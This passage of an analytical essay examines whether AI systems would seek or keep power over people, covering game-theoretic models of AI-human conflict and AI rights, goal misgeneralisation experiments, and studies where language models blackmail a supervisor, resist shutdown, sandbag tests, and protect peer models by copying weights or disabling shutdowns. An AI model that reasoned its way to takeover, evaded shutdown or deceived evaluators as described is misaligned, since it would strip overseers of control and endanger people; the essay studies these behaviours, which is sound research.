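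For the threat to be the only cause of conflict, an attack on peaceful people would have to destroy so much that the AI got less than 3,000 from it, say 2,500. The AI would then attack only if it expected people to attack. With the published numbers, removing the threat isn't enough to bring peace.

### A bare right not to be harmed

Even under a law against needlessly deleting an AI or changing its goals, a company could still make the AI work for it almost all the time. Salib and Goldstein therefore change the choices in their model so that people can exploit the AI or leave it alone, and the AI can attack or obey.

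| | People exploit the AI | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI obeys | AI 1,500, people 3,500 | 3,000 each |

If an AI expects people to exploit it, it now does better by obeying, and if people expect it to obey, they do better by exploiting it. This keeps the peace only while people exploit the AI, because it would gain by attacking them if they left it alone.

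The arrangement is also fragile. The AI must get more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Both are possible if the two sides have 5,000 to divide, but if attacks were slightly more destructive and left only 3,999, no division could satisfy both. Salib and Goldstein add that the AI would have little reason to trust the law, because every improvement in its treatment would reduce people's profits and people could later repeal its protection.

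### Peace through small bargains

A contract can make both sides better off. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a seller gets a value of 1 from keeping some goods, and a buyer gets 1 from keeping the money. If the buyer values the goods at 6 and pays 3 for them, each ends up with 3. But without enforceable contracts, a buyer who took the goods and refused to pay would end up with 5 and leave the seller with nothing. Each side would expect the other to cheat, so they wouldn't trade. A court removes the temptation to cheat by making cheats pay compensation.

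People and an AI couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because if either side broke it, there might be no courts left, or nobody left to bring a case. But they could make ordinary bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. It would need property rights to keep what it earned. It would also need a right to sue people who damaged it. Otherwise people could legally harm it if it refused their offers, which would make those offers closer to threats.

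In the model, each side gains 3 from every bargain, and they can trade repeatedly but attack only once. After 1,667 bargains, each has earned 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would have brought. An AI that expects to trade for that long does better by keeping the peace. The same is true of people, so the AI has more reason to believe that they will respect its rights.

The AI must still believe that people will trade rather than attack. If it expects an attack, it does better by attacking, as before. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which both sides do best if they cooperate, but each has reason to cooperate only if it trusts the other to do the same. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak. People would then show that they meant to cooperate by giving up profits they could have taken by force.

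The figure of 1,667 makes peace look easier than it is, because the model gives a side that attacks 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned. In a smaller example from the article's appendix, three rounds of trade at 4 each bring in 12 and attacking brings in 10, so trade is better. But if the AI could trade twice, keep the 8 it had earned and then attack, it would have 18. Such an AI would compare attacking only with the trade still to come. With the larger numbers, it would stay peaceful only if it always expected at least 1,667 more bargains, however many it had already made.

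The AI would also have to be patient. If each bargain were worth 0.1 per cent less to it than the one before, an endless series of bargains would be worth only 3,000 in total, less than attacking at once. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean that more bargains were needed, but at this rate no number of bargains would be enough.

The evidence that trade prevents violence comes from studies of people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but in neither case was one side about to become better than the other at every kind of work.

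### When promises stop being binding

Political scientists have studied the problem of trust as a cause of war. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies their standard model, in which two sides can divide a pot of resources or fight over it. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent of the pot, each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any deal that gave each of them more. Most conflicts end without war, because fighting destroys things that the two sides could have shared.

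People and an AI may fail to reach a deal if they disagree about who would win. For example, if the AI puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent, it will want at least 64 per cent of the pot. If people put their own chance at 60 per cent, they will want at least 48 per cent, and the two demands add up to 112 per cent. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI. Nobody has fought such a war before, and an AI's score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how it would do in one. People may also assume that AI systems will always be docile, and both sides have reason to bluff.

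Even if both sides agree on the odds of winning a war, they may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose the AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning today and will have a 90 per cent chance next year, and that war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. By fighting now, people can expect 56 per cent of the total. The AI could promise them 60 per cent forever, but next year it could expect 72 per cent from a war, so it would have no reason to leave them more than 28. People who foresee this do better to attack now, which gives an AI that expects the attack a reason to strike first.

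An off switch is particularly hard to negotiate over, because accepting one would weaken the AI in every later negotiation. People would have reason to refuse an AI the right to improve itself, because that would strengthen its position in those negotiations. To reduce the danger, Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities. A war might also be hard to contain. Human enemies often limit a war by sparing each other's civilians or stopping at a border, but AI systems might have no civilians or territory. Goldstein suggests giving them some territory, perhaps Antarctica.

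The same model can describe an AI that has almost nothing to fear from people. Suppose it has a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 1 per cent of what is at stake. It can expect to get about 98 per cent by fighting, so people could get at most 2 per cent in a deal. That share would shrink towards zero as people became less able to do harm. Goldstein excludes such cases, comparing them to people stepping on ant-hills. In this kind of bargaining, the AI has no reason to offer anything to people who can't do damage, unless it wants something they can provide.

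### What would people have to sell?

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if people have nothing to offer. People could sell the AI resources that it valued more than they did, but once those were sold, peace would depend on the value of human work. People might stay better than AI at some jobs, such as delicate manual work, for longer than expected, but Salib and Goldstein think AI will probably overtake them at everything eventually.

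Trade could still happen because of comparative advantage, the principle behind Yudkowsky's example of the hot dogs and buns. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI searching for prime numbers. It could look after its own servers better than people could, but any computing time it spent steering repair robots would be lost to the search. So it might have people do the repairs in exchange for something else, perhaps the formula for a vaccine. The better it became at finding primes, the more it would lose by doing other work, and the more it could gain from hiring people.

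This works only if people don't use much of whatever the AI is short of. The AI is unlikely to be short of time, because it can copy itself. If it is short of specialised computer chips, it can hire people, who don't need those chips to live. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein say that an AI short of it will have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a powerful AI would solve its energy shortage, perhaps with fusion reactors, and then be limited by chips instead.

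However, an AI that is short of chips has reason to build chip factories, which need land and power that people are using. Yudkowsky's objection about buying sunlight and Soares's about replacing people with better trading partners then apply again.

The repeated game also leaves out anything the AI would produce with what it had seized. If the captured factories brought in 2 units a round, trade at 3 units a round would take just over 5,000 rounds to overtake the attack, instead of 1,667. If the factories brought in 3 units or more, trade would never overtake it.

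Even if people's work stayed valuable, the AI might not leave them free. Salib and Goldstein assume that war would end trade by killing the workers, but an AI with firm control could force people to work. If we swap the roles in their table about exploitation, an AI whose human subjects obeyed would get 3,500 by exploiting them and 3,000 by leaving them alone. The value of their work would therefore give the AI a reason to keep control of them.

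An AI might still choose to pay people if they worked better free than captive. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could get more out of weak AI systems by bargaining with them than by dominating them, and the same could be true of a powerful AI dealing with people. Employers often struggle to force people to do good work when they can't easily check it, though an AI that could watch every worker all day would have less of this problem.

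Salib and Goldstein also propose keeping people strong enough that an AI would lose a lot by attacking them. For example, people could build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. This might deter an AI that couldn't disable the system. But it would also make people a threat to the AI, which would give the AI a reason to look for a way to disable the system.

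Another worry is that an AI could use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein answer that if an AI owned property, courts could fine it for improving itself without human oversight or for failing to report how it used its computers. They also argue that in their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst the rights would delay the conflict. They concede that people might then face a much stronger opponent.

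### Would AIs protect property for their own sake?

Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as a single player. If there were many systems with different goals, they would need rules about who owned what. Each might then avoid robbing people, because doing so could weaken the rules that protected its own property.

The Portuguese Inquisition, which Salib and Goldstein cite for another purpose, shows how this could work. It confiscated the property of the people it convicted, many of them wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants who had lent them money couldn't get it back, and became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. AI systems that had lent money to people or owned businesses with them would likewise lose something if another AI seized human property.

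But the Inquisition carried on despite the damage to trade, and it used the money it seized to find more victims. AI systems could also settle their debts with people first, then agree to respect only each other's property. An AI that was falling behind the others would have the most reason to object, since it might be the next to lose its protection. The argument is therefore strongest when AI systems have close business ties with people and no AI is sure of staying ahead of the others. A single AI in control of everything would not need to protect its property from anyone.

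Secure property wouldn't give people back their power either. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems might not need the vote for their property to be safe, since courts in the United States enforce the contracts of immigrants who can't vote in many elections. People ruled by AI systems could likewise have secure homes and savings but no say in how the world was run.

### The best peaceful alternative

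*When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith, 2025) offers a way to weigh the threat and the gains from trade together. Carlsmith gives three conditions for serious concern: the AI can plan strategically, it cares about long-term outcomes, and its incentives make seeking power its most rational choice. He expects AI systems to meet the first two by default. The third depends on how their prospects from seeking power compare with the best they could achieve peacefully.

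Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI and a failed one is worth 0. If the AI expects people to delete it soon, its best peaceful option might be worth only 5, so a takeover with a 6 per cent chance of success is worth trying. If the law let it own computers and pursue its goal on them, its best peaceful option might be worth 60, and a takeover would be worth trying only if the chance of success were above 60 per cent. Legal rights could therefore do a lot to deter an AI that was unsure of winning, even if its goals stayed the same.

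Law and agreement would matter less to an AI that was sure of winning. Carlsmith suggests that the classic argument for power-seeking assumes an AI so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over easily and in many ways. Such an AI needn't worry about failure, and if it objected to one method, it could choose another.

An AI that already controls people doesn't have to win a fight for control. If keeping control is worth 100 to it, a promise not to harm it after it lets go protects it from a loss but gives it nothing in return for the control it gives up. For the AI to let go, doing so must be worth more than 100. That might be true if, for example, the AI had kept its contracts for so long while gaining power that it had come to value keeping them.

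## Can a habit learned under threat continue when the threat is gone?

Laws and bargains can influence an AI only if it compares keeping control with giving it up, and training might produce an AI that doesn't. If keeping people under guard helped it often enough during training, it might continue after they had become harmless, and a credible promise that the AI would be safe would not change its behavior.

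The AI might have a habit, meaning that it reacts to certain situations in a fixed way without checking whether the reaction still helps. Or it might have come to value control as a final goal, in which case it would also plan ways to get more of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation in a way that covers both, because a system only has to behave as if it were capably pursuing the wrong goal, whether or not it represents any goal internally.

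### Apples, monsters and shields

Shah and colleagues built a simple game called Monster Gridworld, in which an agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The monsters chase the agent and have a 20 per cent chance each turn of moving twice, so it can't simply outrun them. The agent can carry up to ten shields but earns no points for picking them up.

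The best strategy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues trained three groups of ten agents, one group each on games of 25, 100 and 200 steps. The agents in each group began from different random starting points and trained for at least 3 billion steps each. The researchers discarded the best and worst agents in each group, then tested each of the other eight from each group in 100 games of 200 steps.

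Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step games had little experience of a world without them. In the longer test games, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters. After that, the agents trained on 200-step games picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random, while those trained on 25-step games kept collecting shields and got fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step games behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step games.

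The effect was only partial, because the short-game agents still ate some apples. Their behaviour fell somewhere between "prefer shields when monsters are present" and "always prefer shields". The agents may also have collected shields as a precaution. They had rarely seen the monsters gone, so they had little evidence that the monsters wouldn't come back, and spare shields would be useful if they did. In that case the agents were responding to a remaining threat, and might have stopped collecting shields if they had had better information.

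### Too many keys

Agents can also collect too much of something useful when nothing threatens them. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the keys-and-chests experiment that Thorstad recounts. The agent explores a maze and gets a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. The test reversed the ratio, which made half the keys useless.

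The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although the delay reduced its discounted reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was already carrying. That mistake looks more like a reaction to the sight of a key than part of a plan to own as many keys as possible, since such a plan would give the agent no reason to chase keys it already had.

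Both experiments used small neural networks that learned one simple game, and both are several years old. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the effect, so we can't learn much from them about how often it would happen by accident.

### Why reward may not separate the two rules

An agent in Monster Gridworld could learn to collect shields only while there are monsters, or to collect them always. An agent would act the same way under either rule until the monsters are gone. In an invented example, the monsters last for 24 steps and an agent looking for apples finds one every four steps.

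| Length of game | Steps without monsters | Extra apples for an agent that stops collecting shields |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 76 | 19 |
| 200 | 176 | 44 |

In the short games, the better rule earns a quarter of a point more, which is small compared with the points an agent can lose to monsters. If every game ended with monsters still on the grid, the two rules would earn the same, and training would favour neither.

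The same could happen to an AI that learns to protect a computer network. If every training exercise includes an attack, an AI that always locks people out earns the same reward as one that locks them out only during attacks. This can happen even if the designers reward the right behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes this point about an agent that learns from labels that are always correct. The agent might learn to predict the correct label or the label that the human engineer would give, and the two differ only when the engineer would be wrong. Redwood Research says more generally that training selects for motives that lead to rewarded behaviour, and that very different motives can do that.

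When training rewards two rules equally, which one an agent learns depends on what the training method makes easy to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of the cases they counted, although its training had rewarded colour and shape equally. They expect agents to pick up a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent signs of progress. "Always defend" is simpler than "defend when attacked", because the agent doesn't have to recognise an attack.

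### Would broader training prevent it?

Thorstad accepts that simple agents go wrong in this way, but argues that such errors become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations, as happens with people. He writes that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake. When he put the idea to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, it rejected the plan as inefficient. It also refused, on moral grounds, to consider giving everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner.

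The experiments support part of this. In CoinRun, the game in which agents ran past the coin to the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2 per cent of training levels had the coin in a random place. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere. Sometimes training has to vary more. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and the agents kept relying on the corner until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

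But in each case the extra training varied the feature that had misled the agent, and training that doesn't vary it might not help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to the keys and chests and compares two kinds of maze. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves almost like one that wants only chests, so a developer could add a million of these mazes and learn very little about which agent they had. Most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests expose the difference.

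Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a major world war. People's ability to switch off or retrain an AI could be another. The AI's training could then cover nearly all of human knowledge but never let it practice giving up control once people had become harmless. Text about releasing prisoners or ending wars might teach it to give up control when a threat ends, and Thorstad's argument depends on how well such lessons carry over to new situations.

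GPT-4o's statements about a plan are weak evidence on this, because a model can describe the right rule and follow another. Shah and colleagues gave a language model called Gopher ten example conversations, each solving a sum with two unknown numbers by asking for both. They also told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. Gopher did well with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, following the pattern in the examples instead of the written instruction. However, Gopher is much weaker than current models, and it picked up this pattern from the prompt, not from training.

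Thorstad adds that no known case of goal misgeneralisation is nearly severe enough for an AI to disempower humanity. That is true of these games. But an AI that had already taken control because people were dangerous would need a much smaller error to keep control, since it would only have to carry on as before. It could do this even if it knew that people had become harmless. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the Covid pandemic to book restaurants for its user, Alice. During the pandemic it keeps booking them, although it knows she would prefer a video call, because it has learned to pursue restaurant bookings rather than her preferences.

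A language-model version of Monster Gridworld would train some models on tasks with constant attacks on their work and others on tasks with intermittent attacks, then compare them after the attacks had stopped. Recent studies of goal generalisation come close to this, but with simpler agents. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers more than 100 ways of training agents and tests each in over 250 unfamiliar environments to find out whether knowing the training is enough to predict the behaviour. It notes that comparatively little is known about the effects of training an agent on several goals in sequence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation. Experiments on shutdown resistance use language models, but they mostly remove the threat from the model's instructions without changing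 its training.

### Would the habit wear off?

An agent may keep a habit even when it can observe the harm. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, which they did not set up on purpose, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert that did so. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed the bot, even though it could see that it was losing points. It did far worse than if it had moved at random.

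That agent had stopped learning by then, but an AI that controlled people for years might keep learning. Shah and colleagues also built a world in which an agent earns points by chopping down trees and never stops learning. It became good at chopping, cut down nearly all the trees, earned almost nothing for a long time, and eventually learned to leave enough standing for the rest to grow back. When the researchers changed the world so that trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, the agent never recovered, because it had nothing left to learn from. An AI that never released anyone would likewise never experience what happens after release, so its habit could last indefinitely.

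An AI that can examine and rewrite itself might remove the habit, because needless guarding would waste resources it could use for its goals. If control had become a final goal, the AI would not have this reason to remove it and, by Omohundro's and Bostrom's reasoning, would try to protect it from change. A habit and a final goal might look the same in a short experiment, but a final goal is much more likely to make a capable AI keep control permanently.

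### Seeking power without a chance of success

Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that AI models could seek power even when power served no further goal and their plans had no plausible chance of working. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) could give them this tendency directly. It could also come from the persona a model adopts, since models learn from human writing to imitate many kinds of characters, including ambitious ones.

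The tendency would be dangerous because AI abilities are uneven. A model might be excellent at a task with a clear test of success, such as hacking into a computer, but bad at judging whether the hack would help a larger plan. It could then competently carry out a harmful step in a hopeless scheme. Carlsmith's comparison between a takeover and the best peaceful alternative would not predict this, because such a model doesn't act on the comparison. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from rational power-seeking, and recommends focusing more on limiting what AI systems are able to do.

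Taylor supports the argument with three scenarios, which show how such a failure could happen but not how likely it is. A model this bad at planning would also be unlikely to gain control of everyone. For control to last out of habit, an AI would have to plan well enough to take over but not reconsider whether to stay in control. That is possible if it thinks about how to guard people but never about whether it should.

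### Telling a habit from a calculation

Two agents with the same final goal, abilities and beliefs about their situation should act alike however they were trained, provided both calculate what would serve that goal. If only one keeps harmless people under guard, its training has left it with something besides these. Monster Gridworld nearly meets these conditions, but the agents may have differed in whether they expected the monsters to return. That difference would not matter once an agent was carrying ten shields, the limit, because another would give it no extra protection even if the monsters came back. An agent that still went for shields instead of apples could not be taking a precaution.

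The equivalent for an AI in control of people would be to make control a clear loss, by having the AI believe that people were permanently harmless, that releasing them would take almost no effort, and that guarding them used more resources than it brought in. An AI that kept control because it had calculated that this prevented a threat or gained resources would then let people go. An AI acting from habit would continue, as would one that valued control enough to accept the loss. To tell these two apart, an experimenter could offer the AI an unfamiliar way of controlling people. An AI that valued control would have reason to use it, while one with only a habit would probably ignore it, because it would not resemble the situations in which the habit had formed.

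If the AI kept control of people under these conditions, that would be stronger evidence than if it let them go, because an AI that suspected a test might let them go just to pass it.

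## What do language models do when the threat is taken out of the experiment?

Researchers can test how a language model responds to a threat by giving it a job in a simulated company and letting it find out that someone plans to replace it. They can then repeat the run without that plan and compare the results. The threat is only a few sentences of text, so it is easy to remove. But changing those sentences can also change how the model interprets its instructions, which causes much of the disagreement about these experiments.

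### Threat, goal conflict, both or neither

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the best-known experiments of this kind in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Thorstad describes one in which Claude 4 had access to fictional emails and could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

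Anthropic also varied the model's reasons for acting against the company. In some runs, the model faced a threat to its continued operation, such as replacement. In some, it faced a goal conflict, meaning that the goal it had been given clashed with what its operators now intended. For example, a company might tell a model to expand its solar business and later decide to sell that business. *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a summary of the study by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the following pattern.

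| | Threat to the model | No threat to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict | Harmful behaviour | Harmful behaviour |
| No goal conflict | Harmful behaviour | Ethical behaviour |

Every model in the study misbehaved in some form, and some let a fictional executive die. But TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) points out that Anthropic designed the situations to have no easy ethical way out. The results therefore show what models can do in such situations, but are a poor guide to how often they would do it in ordinary work.

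In Anthropic's fourth condition, which removed both the threat and the goal conflict, the models behaved well, but they had no reason to act against anybody. The result therefore may not tell us whether an AI would leave people alone once they stopped being dangerous. An AI in control of harmless people might still want their land or electricity, and the models in this condition had nothing like that to gain.

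The runs with only a goal conflict come closer to the case where people are no longer a threat. The model still did harm even though nobody planned to replace it, so the threat of replacement can't fully explain its behavior. But the operators could still stop it from achieving its goal, whereas an AI with full control of people would face neither threat.

In the runs with only a threat, a model that cared only about its goal should let the replacement take over if the replacement would pursue that goal just as well. A model that resisted might value its own survival, doubt that the replacement would share its goal, or be imitating the many stories in which machines fight to stay alive.

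Later work suggests that a threat has much less effect when the model has no strong goal to protect. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes research that Google DeepMind published in March 2026. The researchers traced most of the earlier blackmail and secret self-protection to prompts that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. Without such language, the risk that a model would scheme or sabotage to preserve itself fell to almost nothing. They also found that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts.

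*SchemeArena* (2026) separates the pressure on a model from the goal it receives, and likewise finds that the goal matters more. Models given an explicit long-term goal schemed in 74 to 81 per cent of cases. The four models tested were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all much less capable than the models of late 2026.

One goal in those tests was to establish lasting access and make others dependent on the model, so that it would stay in use. A model that seeks lasting access under that instruction is doing what it was told, even if it acts secretly. The result shows that models will pursue power when told to, but not that they would pursue it without being instructed to. It does suggest one way that control could outlast a threat, because an instruction to stay in use still applies after people become harmless.

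### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran a simpler test that had no affair to exploit or executive to harm. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the models learned that the next use of the command would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems.

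The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the models were instructed to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the instruction was to comply even if this interrupted the task, and to 2 per cent when the instruction took priority over all others.

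Thorstad finds the original rates unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also points out that this was one study of one task, that resistance did no serious harm, and that most of the difficulty came from Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. He thinks the results for the other twelve models might even be evidence against widespread resistance. His reading is fair for the runs with an instruction to comply, but it fits less well with the runs without one, where the most capable models nearly always resisted.

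Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines a close copy of Palisade's test, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini had to keep requesting problems until it received the message "Done", and then submit all its answers. After its third request, it received a warning that another request would shut it down. If it followed its instructions, it could never submit its answers.

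The researchers counted Gemini as complying only if it asked for the next problem straight away. It failed if it looked through the files first or tried to submit the answers early. This is stricter than Palisade's measure, under which a model failed only if it actually avoided shutdown. The table shows how often Gemini complied over 1,000 runs of each version.

| Version of the test | Gemini complied |
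|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same instruction, plus a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. A thousand runs would probably have caught resistance that happened as often as once in 300 runs, but could easily have missed resistance that happened once in 10,000.

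There are at least four possible explanations for why models resisted in the original test, and they predict different results for the later versions.

| Explanation | Shutdown comes after the task | Instructions clearly put shutdown first |
|---|---|---|
| The model values its own survival | Resists, unless it cares more about obeying | Resists, unless it cares more about obeying |
| The model wants to finish the task | Complies | Resists, unless it cares more about obeying |
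| The model can't tell which instruction comes first | Complies | Complies |
| The model thinks it is playing a role or solving a puzzle | Depends on the role or puzzle | Depends on the role or puzzle |

The results fit the third explanation best. When Gemini failed to comply despite being told to, its written reasoning always mentioned a need to complete the task or save its progress. A model that valued survival could have produced the same results only if it cared more about obeying than surviving. Even then, the warning about being wiped should have made obeying harder, but it had no measurable effect.

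Palisade and Google DeepMind both found that clearer instructions made models much more likely to comply, though some resistance remained in Palisade's later runs. Google DeepMind also tried Palisade's new wording in its own version of the test and found it less effective than the wording its researchers had written. A strong drive to survive should not depend so much on wording, although models could still have a weak preference for survival. Google DeepMind concludes that this test is too sensitive to instructions to measure such a preference.

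When the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers, the threat remains but the model no longer has a reason to stay on. The important test for lasting control is the reverse, in which the threat disappears and the AI still has something to achieve. Gemini's readiness to shut down after submitting its answers is good evidence that it didn't value survival very much for its own sake. But we can't infer from this how an AI would behave if its work never ended, as with Bostrom's agent calculating the digits of pi.

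### Does obedience show that the reasoning is absent?

A commenter on the Google DeepMind analysis argued that it answers the wrong question. The commenter thinks models recognise that avoiding shutdown would help them achieve their goals, but for now give more weight to explicit instructions. Developers could write an instruction against each kind of bad behaviour they think of, but a capable model would still find others. The commenter expects models' reasoning about what would help their goals to grow stronger as companies train them on longer tasks.

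One of the researchers replied that a model might resist shutdown because it would stop the model's current task, or because training had given the model a general tendency to preserve itself. The researcher thought the first explanation was enough to account for the results and that the second, though possible, was unnecessary. The commenter saw no important difference between them, since the argument for instrumental convergence has always been that many particular tasks give a reason to avoid shutdown.

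The commenter is right that the difference hardly matters at the beginning of a takeover, because a model that blocks shutdown to finish one task has still blocked it. But it matters a great deal for how long control would last. A model that resists only to finish its maths problems has no reason to resist afterwards, while a general tendency to preserve itself would persist across tasks. A single task could have the same effect if it was long enough, though, and people increasingly use models for long-running work.

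### Failing on purpose

Another group of experiments tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly because a good result would lead to unwelcome changes. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, describe a version in which a model takes an arithmetic test to decide whether it can be released for use. It then reads in a document that a model scoring above 50 per cent won't be released and will have its knowledge of arithmetic removed.

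DeepSeek R1 could score close to 100 per cent, but it scored 50 or less in about 60 per cent of runs. Its written reasoning often quoted the opening of the prompt, which said that the testers wanted to find out whether it could be deployed. R1 combined this with the 50 per cent rule and concluded that they wanted it to score low. Its low scores may therefore have been an attempt to do what the testers wanted rather than to protect itself from being altered.

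Gerson and Aditya then made two changes that clarified what the testers wanted and left the consequences in place. In one, they removed the sentence about deployment, made the document longer and marked the rule as a note for developers. In the other, they moved the rule to a record of past edits, with a comment that it still applied. R1's rate of low scores fell to 6.5 and 4.2 per cent, close to how often it scored that badly by accident. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6 per cent to zero when they combined the two changes.

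In the comments on *Why did my model do that?*, a companion article, a researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 argued that confusion might explain R1's behavior but not everything o3 had done. In the earlier study, the researchers had varied both the wording of the prompt and the consequences of a high score. They found significant sandbagging by o3 with many prompts that never mentioned deployment, as long as a high score meant losing abilities or not being deployed. They found none with other consequences.

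Gerson and Aditya had asked for this comparison, and one of them agreed that it answered their objection. They had already conceded that they overstated their conclusion about o3. The critic claims only that at least some of o3's sandbagging was meant to avoid the consequences.

If the critic is right, this is unusually direct evidence about the threat motive. When the researchers kept the test but replaced the threat to the model with some other consequence, o3 stopped sandbagging rather than continuing out of habit. But the only benefit of deliberately failing a test is avoiding the consequences of passing. Control over people could also bring resources, so an AI might not give it up so readily.

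The critic also warned that researchers can nearly always find a change of wording that makes bad behaviour disappear. If they then conclude that the model was only confused, they will explain away real misconduct. Gerson and Aditya replied that they had developed their changes on R1 and applied them to o3 without further adjustment, so they had not searched for wording that happened to work on o3. That is a good defence of their method, but the warning still applies to any experiment that removes a threat, because the new text may also remove something else that affected the model.

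### Protecting somebody else

In the experiments so far, the model stood to lose something. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, led by the computer scientist Dawn Song, instead threatened a second model and watched what the first one did. They call the result peer preservation. Kahn reports that all seven leading models they tested showed it to a significant degree.

At a fictional AI company, one model has to assess another's work or manage the server that stores the other model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If the first model does its job honestly, the second will be shut down or deleted. The prompt contains no request to prevent this and, unlike the prompts that Google DeepMind had criticised, no emphasis on achieving a goal.

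Some models raised another model's marks to keep it above the shutdown threshold, changed settings to prevent its shutdown, or copied its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7 per cent of runs when the records showed that the two models had worked well together. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights in up to 97 per cent of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more open about it, refusing to complete the task and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. All seven models gave some protection even to models they had worked badly with.

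The study also measured how often models protected themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 1 per cent of runs when it was alone and in 31 per cent when another model was present. The threat to Gemini 3 Pro was the same in both cases, so self-preservation alone doesn't explain the difference. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its own shutdown would leave the other model without a partner.

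*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication of the main experiments on five of the models, found effects in the same direction in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points, and the original researchers also got different figures when they reran it with the same set-up. The very high rate for that model is therefore weak evidence.

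The replication then replaced the threatened model with a human employee who would be fired after a low mark. The four models tested here protected the employee about as much as they had protected another AI, so this result is little evidence that AI systems side with each other against people. The models may instead have learned to avoid harming anyone they work with, and done so here even though their instructions didn't allow it.

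The effect of reasoning also varied by model. When the researchers allowed more of it, Gemini 3 Flash protected its colleague more often, while GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 did so less often. Kimi K2.5 was rarely confused about its instructions. In 99 per cent of the misaligned runs that the researchers classified, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was acting against its instructions and gave a justification. Ambiguity in the instructions, which explains most of Palisade's results, is therefore a weaker explanation here.

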